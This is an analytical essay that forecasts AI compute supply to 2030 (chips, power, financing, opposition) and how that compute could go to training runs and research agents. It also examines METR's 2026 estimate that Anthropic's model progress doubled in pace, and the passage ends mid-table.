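Even a finished data centre may have to wait for chips. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that memory and packaging, not processors, held back production in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

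Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors could replace data centres as the main limit on compute in 2027 or 2028. If so, any forecast in gigawatts would overstate the available compute, because some data centres would be partly empty.

Demand for chips shows few signs of weakening. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Rising prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories, but these will do little to ease the shortage before it is due to end.

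### Electricity

Official projections of electricity demand imply much slower growth than the construction industry expects. The IEA's central projection was that data centres of all kinds would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the IEA had raised its 2030 figure to roughly 1,000.

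An increase of 465 terawatt-hours a year equals 53 gigawatts running day and night. Data centres rarely run at full power, so if they drew 60% of their maximum on average, the increase would require about 90 gigawatts of new capacity over five years. SemiAnalysis expects more than half of that to open in 2027 alone, so one of the two forecasts is probably badly wrong.

The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If efficiency improves by 40% a year over the five years from 2025, each unit of electricity will support 5.4 times as much computing, and total computing power would grow about 16-fold. That would raise the total from 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to between 260 and 320 million in 2030.

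Forecasts for the United States vary as widely. In an earlier report, Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity there by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that demand could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continues. US industry as a whole averaged 120 gigawatts in 2025.

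The difficulty for developers is connecting to the grid, which can take longer than constructing the data centre. Many American developers therefore plan to burn natural gas on site, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. On-site plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because they have no grid to fall back on. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which is less than one year's construction at the 2026 pace. Most of the growth therefore has to come through the grid. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, fell 6.8 gigawatts short of its reliability requirement when it bought generating capacity for 2028–29.

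Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find enough power, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures support this. New power infrastructure accounts for $0.4 billion, or about 5%, of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt campus, so paying three times as much for it would raise the total by only about a tenth. The existing grid would also have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, all of it at times of peak demand. Operators have been reluctant to do this because training runs need steady power. Electricity looks more likely to delay particular sites, perhaps by a year or more, than to put a fixed limit on total computing power.

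### Money

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment makes up around two-thirds of this, and the building most of the rest. The cost can be lower when a company uses its own chips. The New Carlisle data centre, which uses Amazon's chips, works out at about $32 billion per gigawatt.

At $41 billion per gigawatt, 25 gigawatts would cost $1.0 trillion and 50 gigawatts $2.1 trillion. Epoch AI projects that the five largest US buyers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) will invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, although some of that will go to things other than AI. Those five could therefore fund roughly Gerstner's 25 gigawatts themselves, but SemiAnalysis's 50 would require about another $1 trillion from other companies and lenders. SemiAnalysis counts slightly under $1 trillion in binding data-centre leases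 signed in 2026, which suggests that such money exists. But tenants pay leases over many years, so those leases would not cover $1 trillion of construction in 2027.

The five companies' investment is also set to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026, and they increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that repayment of this debt depends on a few tenants, uncertain demand for AI, and equipment that quickly becomes obsolete. If investors lost confidence, construction could slow within a year or two, though there is little sign of that yet. After a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged in *AI data centers* that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

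The money becomes much harder to raise towards 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts by 2032. Including spending on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is a larger share than US canals, railways or highways took during their booms. US investment in AI data centres and equipment was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, so it would have to more than double and then stay high.

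Even that would not keep chip sales on trend. The largest buyers have increased their investment by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys around 30% more computing power than a year earlier, so the computing power they buy grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). To keep sales growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise 1.9-fold a year. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2030, or nearly 7% of the world's current annual output. For sales to grow 3.3-fold a year, spending would have to reach $16 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such spending is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

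### Local opposition

Americans have turned against data centres quickly. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71% opposed building an AI data centre in their area. The Pew Research Center found that 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% at the start of the year. This matters for the world total because the United States has received 72% of all AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

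So far the opposition has stopped few large projects. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight that opponents contested or blocked, or that developers cancelled, but the list is incomplete. SemiAnalysis argues that local bans on construction matter less than people think, a view that also suits its business. Half-built campuses will almost certainly open, so opposition can't change the 2027 figures much. It could delay data centres due in 2029 and 2030, because they still need permits and developers who lose a site may need a year to find another.

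### Three paths to 2030

The paths below start from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. They assume that each gigawatt opened in 2027 holds 1.4 million and that the number per new gigawatt rises by 40% a year.

| Path | Assumption about new capacity | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25 GW a year from 2027 | 140 million | 300 million |
| Middle | 40 GW in 2027, then 10 GW more each year | 210 million | 640 million |
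| High | Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year through 2028, then 105 GW a year | 340 million | 1.0 billion |

The low path assumes that Gerstner is right about 2027 and that construction never picks up again, because lenders lend less or grid connections stay scarce. The path's total for 2030 is within the range implied by the IEA's projection. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast averages 23 gigawatts a year in the United States. If the country keeps its present share, that implies about 32 gigawatts a year worldwide, which is between the low and middle paths.

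In the middle path, construction grows steadily instead of exponentially. At $41 billion per gigawatt, yearly spending would rise from $1.6 trillion in 2027 to $2.9 trillion in 2030. If chip efficiency improves by 25% a year instead of 40%, the 2030 total falls from 640 million to 470 million.

The high path requires about 105 gigawatts in 2028, twice what SemiAnalysis expects for 2027, and spending of $4.3 trillion a year after that. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030, they would lead to the 2.1 billion in the earlier table, but that would require about 335 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030 alone, costing nearly $14 trillion. Only an economy already transformed by AI could build that much, so such growth can't be assumed in a forecast of when the transformation begins.

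All three totals count chips sold. With a quarter's delay for installation, roughly 10% to 20% fewer would be running at each date.

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, world compute grows about 1.5-fold a year on the low path, 1.9-fold on the middle one and 2.1-fold on the high one. All three rates are slower than the 2.6-fold annual growth used in Kwa's model until 2029, although a leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world total while its share is rising. How much the difference matters depends on what drives software efficiency. The table shows how long a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take at each rate. In the middle column, software efficiency improves 5-fold a year regardless of hardware growth. In the last column, software growth slows proportionally when hardware growth slows, as it would if experiment compute drove algorithmic progress.

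| Growth of compute | Software keeps improving 5-fold a year | Software slows with hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6-fold a year (Kwa) | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| High path | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| Middle path | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| Low path | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |

The low path for gigawatts delays the date by almost two and a half years compared with the high path if software progress depends on compute, but by only about five months if software improves by itself.

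## How much of that compute could go to training and AI researchers

Forecasters state thresholds in FLOP or in the amount of research AI can do, while supply projections are in chips and gigawatts. Converting chips into training runs or AI researchers is simple arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how a company divides its hardware between the two.

### From chips to training runs

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. It cannot keep up that speed through a whole run, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Developers call the fraction of peak speed they achieve utilisation, and 40% is a common assumption. The New Carlisle campus has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) it could perform

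700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 24 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law and about five times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 (roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP), the largest known training run in Epoch AI's key figures. If Meta's Hyperion reaches its projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, running it for 100 days would provide 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

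### Why final runs are much smaller

Some of the gap between these figures and actual runs has technical causes. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of only 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers.

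Developers also can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for years. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months, since a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and at that rate will reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so when runs stop getting longer, training compute may grow more slowly even if growth in chip supply doesn't slow.

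But the main reason is that companies want their chips for other things. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6% of it. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. (These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP.)

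Customers use much of the remaining hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. If final training runs again took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute. OpenAI's compute grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during that year, with an average of around 900,000. At 30% utilisation, that average could perform 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The 5% used for final runs would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, divided among all the models OpenAI released.

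Anthropic's share may be smaller still. It had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 840,000 to 1.7 million. Those chips alone could have performed about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 2026. Most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP each, which is less than 1% of that total. Anthropic could have trained far larger models but chose to use its chips differently. Estimates of the next model's size based on the size of the largest data centre will therefore be much too high.

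Figures for other uses are scarce. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, about two-fifths of its expected total expenses. No leading developer regularly publishes a full breakdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report one, for example every two weeks, and that outside auditors check the figures. Its sample report uses illustrative numbers, with 19% of compute going to customers, 64% to research that improves capabilities and 7% sitting idle.

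### From chips to AI researchers

The chips that train a model can also run it as a research assistant. To produce one token, a model performs one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter (in a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the total). This gives a simple estimate of how many agents a company could run at once:

number of agents = usable FLOP per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

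Suppose a company sets aside 10^20 usable FLOP per second, the output of 250,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the model has 2 × 10^11 active parameters and each agent produces 100 tokens per second, the company can run 10^20 / (2 × 2 × 10^11 × 100), or 2.5 million agents. With ten times as many active parameters, it could run 250,000.

Both figures are upper limits, because a chip generating text often spends more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each session needs a full read for every new token, so the rack serves hundreds of sessions together and produces a token for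 each of them from the same read.

Each session also has a cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the model reads to produce each new token. Sessions can share the weights, but they usually can't share their caches. At about 8,500 tokens of text, a cache takes up 0.28 gigabytes. With 869 sessions, the rack reads about 740 gigabytes per pass, including the weights. If each session instead holds 128,000 tokens, as a coding agent's might, the total is about 4,100 gigabytes and each pass takes more than five times as long.

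Long contexts also need more computation, because the model must process the input before answering and each token takes more work when the context is longer. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, could generate with this model. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. If the formula's 2.5 million agents fell by the same factor of 40, about 60,000 would remain.

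That reduction is probably too large for real agents. Epoch AI treats each request as new, but an agent in a long session can reuse its cache and process only what has changed. However, SemiAnalysis reports that cached data from long sessions fills the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of it to slower storage.

Newer chips have eased these limits, which allowed the capacity to run agents to grow 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes the index behind this result, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as compute. A forecaster who counted only FLOP per second would have underestimated that year's growth in potential AI researchers by almost half. Reinforcement learning should benefit too, since much of it consists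 of generating text. This difference in growth may not last, though. In Epoch AI's model from May 2026, memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold, and compute becomes the main limit again in the long run.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on the hardware that manufacturers produce from 2025 to 2027. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, work out how many chips these could supply, and multiply by the number of agents per chip. Agents based on the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work 168 hours a week, that is about 33 to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

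Only a small part of this workforce would do AI research. If a leading developer had 12% of the hardware and used 6% of its share for research agents, it could run between 240,000 and 1.2 million of them. That is still far more than the few thousand people it employs. But these counts are not adjusted for quality, and an agent that works all week may do less useful research than a person does in an hour.

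### AI 2027's forecast and what has happened since

The 6% in that calculation comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the leading company to have 15% to 20% of it. He expected that company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, partly from new chips and partly from a rising share of the world's stock. The table compares the forecast with later estimates, using OpenAI as the leading company.

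| Quantity | AI 2027's forecast | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million, if sales stay on trend |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of those running |
| Its compute costs in 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Its compute costs in 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
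| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |

The supply figures have held up well, though they were too low for 2026. Revenue has also grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast that the leading company's revenue would reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, but Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's was already approaching $45 billion in May.

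The forecast for training runs was eight times too high compared with Grok 4, and at least 40 times too high compared with most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Dean's best guess had been that training runs would take 40% of the leading company's compute through 2026 and research experiments only 4% to 6%. His categories don't quite match Denain and Wu's, since he counts synthetic data separately and may include runs that never led to a product. Even so, experiments and other research clearly took a much larger share than he assumed, and final runs a much smaller one. Someone could therefore have predicted the world's chip supply almost perfectly and still overestimated training compute by an order of magnitude.

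Dean expected the share of compute used for experiments to rise to 35% in 2027, because experiment compute would become the bottleneck as AI took over the research. Research agents would get only 6%, because a larger number of them would not have enough chips for their experiments. That 6% would be enough to run 300,000 agents in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, at roughly 20 times human thinking speed or faster.

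He calculated these numbers from the memory capacity of a hypothetical 2027 chip, which he put at 17.8 terabytes. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5 terabytes in 4-bit form, leaving room on the chip for the caches of about 440 agents with 20,000 tokens each. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens per second each. If the company wanted faster agents instead, it could spread each copy of the model over ten chips, with ten agents per copy, and run 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens per second each. The forecast assumes a compromise between these extremes.

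The early 2027 figure looks too high. By the formula for FLOP, 300,000 agents each producing 230 tokens per second with a model of this size need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The 400,000 H100-equivalents Dean set aside would reach about 1.6 × 10^21 if 4-bit arithmetic were four times as fast as 16-bit. The chips would have to run at 86% of their peak speed just to generate text, while Epoch AI's comparison with real systems found 65%. Longer contexts would also fill the memory sooner, with space for about 70 agents per chip at 128,000 tokens. By the end of 2027, Dean's model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters, and the hardware could easily run the agents.

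Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many research agents they run, but use is rising quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay. If this use took up 1% of a company's compute and kept doubling monthly, it would take up all of it within about eight months, even if total compute kept growing fourfold a year. The growth will therefore have to slow soon, or agents will start to take compute from experiments and customers.

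### Why the leaders' growth has to slow

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. It could grow faster than the total because the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can still take capacity from other users and from each other. Anthropic, for example, has rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and came close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

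OpenAI's compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for long. At that rate, the company would have about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 28 million a year later. On the middle supply path from the previous section, that would be 13% and then 26% of the world total. OpenAI would need more than half of the total by the end of 2028. By the end of 2029 it would need about 450 million H100-equivalents, but the whole world would have only 370 million. If OpenAI instead held 20% of the world's compute in 2030, its compute would grow an average of about 2.1-fold a year from the end of 2026.

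A slowdown would still leave a great deal of compute. The table shows what a company with a fifth of the world's chips could do at the end of 2030, assuming that final training runs use 5% of a year's compute at 30% utilisation and that 6% of the chips run agents like those in the formula's first example.

| Supply path | Company's H100-equivalents | All chips on one 100-day run | A year's final runs | Agents, before memory limits |
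| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60 million | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3 × 10^28 FLOP | 36 million |
| Middle | 130 million | 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 77 million |
| High | 200 million | 7 × 10^29 FLOP | 9 × 10^28 FLOP | 120 million |

### Time horizons under a slowdown

Slower growth would matter most for milestones that are still far away in 2028. The clearest model of this is the one by Whitfill and colleagues, which relates time horizon to compute. In simplified form,

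growth of horizon = a × (growth of training compute + b × growth of experiment compute)

Here a is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and b is how much experiments contribute to better algorithms. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, horizons take twice as long to double.

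Suppose the horizon is 8 hours today and doubles every four months. The table shows what happens if compute growth slows in this way after two years.

| Required horizon | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | none |
| One year | 2.7 years | 3.3 years | 8 months |
| 100 years | 4.9 years | 7.7 years | 2.9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a four-year delay in reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, and a seven-year delay at 80%. The same effect explains the difference. Horizons at 80% reliability start out shorter, so more of the doublings needed to reach one month fall after the slowdown.

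These delay estimates come from a model in which only experiment compute improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version that includes human labour, which gives the same result if staff growth slows along with compute growth. But the number of AI systems doing research could keep growing while growth in chip supply slows, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. In that case the model overstates the delay, unless labour is a very poor substitute for compute. The model is a good guide unless AI has taken over much of the research by 2028.

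### Nesov's argument for a long gap

Vladimir Nesov thinks a slowdown could matter even after AI takes over the research. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, he argues that up to two decades could pass between recursive self-improvement (RSI) and a software-only explosion.

Nesov argues that today's models reason much faster than people but acquire deep new skills only when a developer builds the next model, which takes weeks or months. He expects AI to be able to run this whole process by 2028 to 2032. Automating it wouldn't speed it up much, since most of the time is spent waiting for training to finish. Smaller models would train faster, but he doubts they could learn the skills needed to do the research.

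A thousandfold increase in compute would shorten the cycle, but by then the industry could no longer supply that increase quickly. From about 2028, he expects shortages of skilled workers and EUV machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, to limit production. Around 2032, companies would begin to retire old chips almost as fast as they install new ones.

Robots could overcome this limit. AI would make them useful for most physical work within two or three years, and industry would take another three to five years to convert to building them. By 2034 to 2039, robots could build as much computing hardware as human industry does. If their output then doubled every year, it would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years. Building a new model would take a thousandth of the time, so inventions that might otherwise need centuries of research would take months. This brings the latest date for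 takeoff to about 2050.

Nesov presents this as an upper bound. He gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, before the slowdown, because someone could make the missing inventions at any time.

Several commenters doubted the slowdown. One said that chipmakers had foreseen the 2026 shortages too late and would probably not repeat the mistake, and that new chips will be faster. Nesov answered that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer manufacturing processes need more time on the EUV machines for each wafer. Others objected that investors would start building robots long before AI made them profitable, which would shorten the middle of Nesov's timeline.

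His point about waiting for training is good. His weakest assumption is that AI researchers would be hardly any better than people at finding new methods. The experiments behind the Transformer would take about a day on one H100, so a company with hundreds of thousands of agents could test a great many ideas of that size. Many would show their value only in larger runs, but the search still seems unlikely to take decades. The upper bound is also doubtful, because each step of a training run depends on the one before, and a thousand times as many chips may not make the run a thousand times faster.

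### Does supply settle the date?

Suppose a leading company has 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, holds a fifth of the world's compute from the end of 2027, and puts all of its final-run compute (again 5% of the total) into one model. The table shows when that model would reach Crox's threshold for full automation, 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP measured against 2022 software, under each supply path.

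| Supply path | Software improves 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | autumn 2030 | early 2028 |
| Middle | spring 2030 | early 2028 |
| High | end of 2029 | end of 2027 |

The high path has more than three times as much compute in 2030 as the low path, but it brings the date forward by at most nine months. Doubling the yearly software gain brings it forward by two years or more. The threshold matters even more, since using Davidson's original 10^36 would make the dates about three and a half to five and a half years later.

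How the company divides its compute also matters more than the supply path. If it put half of its compute into the final training run instead of 5%, it would reach the threshold roughly 10 to 16 months sooner on the middle path. But it would have less left for experiments, so its software would probably improve more slowly.

Chip supply matters more if experiments drive software progress. In the previous section's calculation for that case, the low and high paths were almost two and a half years apart. Even a perfect forecast of chip supply could only narrow the range of dates, because the threshold and the rate of software progress would still be unknown.

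Compute supply affects how the probability is spread over that range. A forecaster whose uncertainty about the threshold spans many orders of magnitude should expect a higher chance of crossing it in years when effective compute grows quickly. If a leading company's compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year and software progress slows in proportion, each order of magnitude takes twice as long, and the chance of crossing the threshold in any one year falls by about half. The projected buildout is therefore a reason to put more probability on the years before about 2030, and to expect a long wait if the threshold is higher than compute can reach by then.

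## What the speed-up of AI research in 2026 shows

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is the most detailed outside evidence yet on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Few forecasters had expected so large a change so soon, so the finding is a good test of their methods if it is right and AI is the cause.

### What METR measured

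According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

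The main measurement used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace.

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the error in each model's score and ignores the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The evaluators did not all agree that "twice as fast" was the right summary, and they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

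METR could see scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and knew when most of the company's employees gained access to each one. That date matters more for research than the public launch, because employees can use a model to help build its successor for months before customers see it. But METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend to some extent, but not METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Publishing all the evidence might not settle how much AI contributed, since METR says much of the redacted material had several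 plausible interpretations.

### Anthropic or the whole field?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Epoch AI's published scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. In March 2024, its Claude 3 Opus had the highest score of any model, at 126.6. By early October 2025, Anthropic's best model was about four points behind OpenAI's, and by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 162. The table shows the yearly gains these scores imply.

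| Best released model | March 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From Anthropic | 12.5 points a year | 22 points a year | 1.8 |
| From any developer | 15 points a year | 17 points a year | 1.1 |

These ratios are rough because each rate depends on only two models, and a single score can easily be wrong by three points. They still fit Brinsa's reported concern that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

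AI could still have helped a developer catch up. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, judged that Anthropic's best internal models sped up engineering more than OpenAI's did. If so, Anthropic should have accelerated more than its competitors. Public scores also leave out other developers' internal models.

Revenue shows a similar pattern. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does.

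### Was it one large model?

Much of the early evidence for a speed-up came from one model, Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's figures, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the same trend. Sceptics suggested that Mythos Preview scored higher simply because it was a much larger model. If so, the jump would not repeat, because larger models need more data centres, and writing code faster does not make those open sooner.

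The size of the jump is consistent with this. Under Ho and colleagues' central estimate of how much capability rises with compute, 5.8 points correspond to about 4.5 times as much training compute, which one unusually large run could have used.

A speed-up that lasts a year is much harder to explain in this way. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain about 12 extra points a year. To get them from compute alone, it would have to make its training runs 24 times larger, on top of their usual growth. METR saw the company's training-compute figures and, as Lorica notes, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which supports this. Even if Mythos Preview took 10^27 FLOP, as one outside guess has it, it would only be on the long-run trend for the largest models.

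The unreleased models are further evidence against a single jump. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and makes it hard to argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one step at Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read that way.

### Reinforcement learning and benchmarks

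A change in training methods has also doubled the measured pace of progress before. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly up to six months ahead.

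On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fit the data well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this setting, which may explain the result. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

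Epoch AI dates the earlier acceleration on its index to April 2024, when the best score began to rise almost twice as fast. AI could do little of the work of AI research at the time, so a doubling of the pace is not evidence of self-improvement unless other causes are ruled out.

The arrival of reasoning models cannot also explain the speed-up of 2026, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and already includes most of their first years. Reinforcement learning could explain it only if it brought a second large gain after October 2025. If that gain came from more compute, METR should have seen it in the figures. If it came from better methods or better training tasks, it counts as software progress, and AI may have helped to produce it.

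Closer tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer that trained more heavily on tasks with checkable answers would see its index score accelerate even if its models' general ability did not. METR has suggested that competitors tune their models more than Anthropic does, which would count against this explanation, but nobody has published the data needed to check that suggestion.

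### More people and more experiments

Anthropic also had more staff, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the gain came from AI.

Ruling out training compute still leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Accounting for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a model in which

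software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its experiment compute, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share applies to METR's 80%, AI labour accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration.

This weakens METR's conclusion for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without the extra experiment compute that produced part of the gain. But in forecasting when progress will accelerate with hardware still growing, it makes sense to count the gain from chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers more productive. Anthropic has not published how much its experiment compute grew, so it is unclear how far Tadepalli's correction applies.

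### How productive researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI must speed up researchers by much more than twofold to double the overall pace, because software supplies only part of progress and labour is only one input to software research. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour uplift u. With s as software's usual share of progress,

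overall speed-up = s × √u + (1 − s)

If s is 0.6, software progress must speed up 2.7-fold and labour about sevenfold to double the overall pace. Cotra raises the labour figure to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside the company.

The next table applies the formula, without her adjustment, to some published estimates of uplift.

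| Estimate | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
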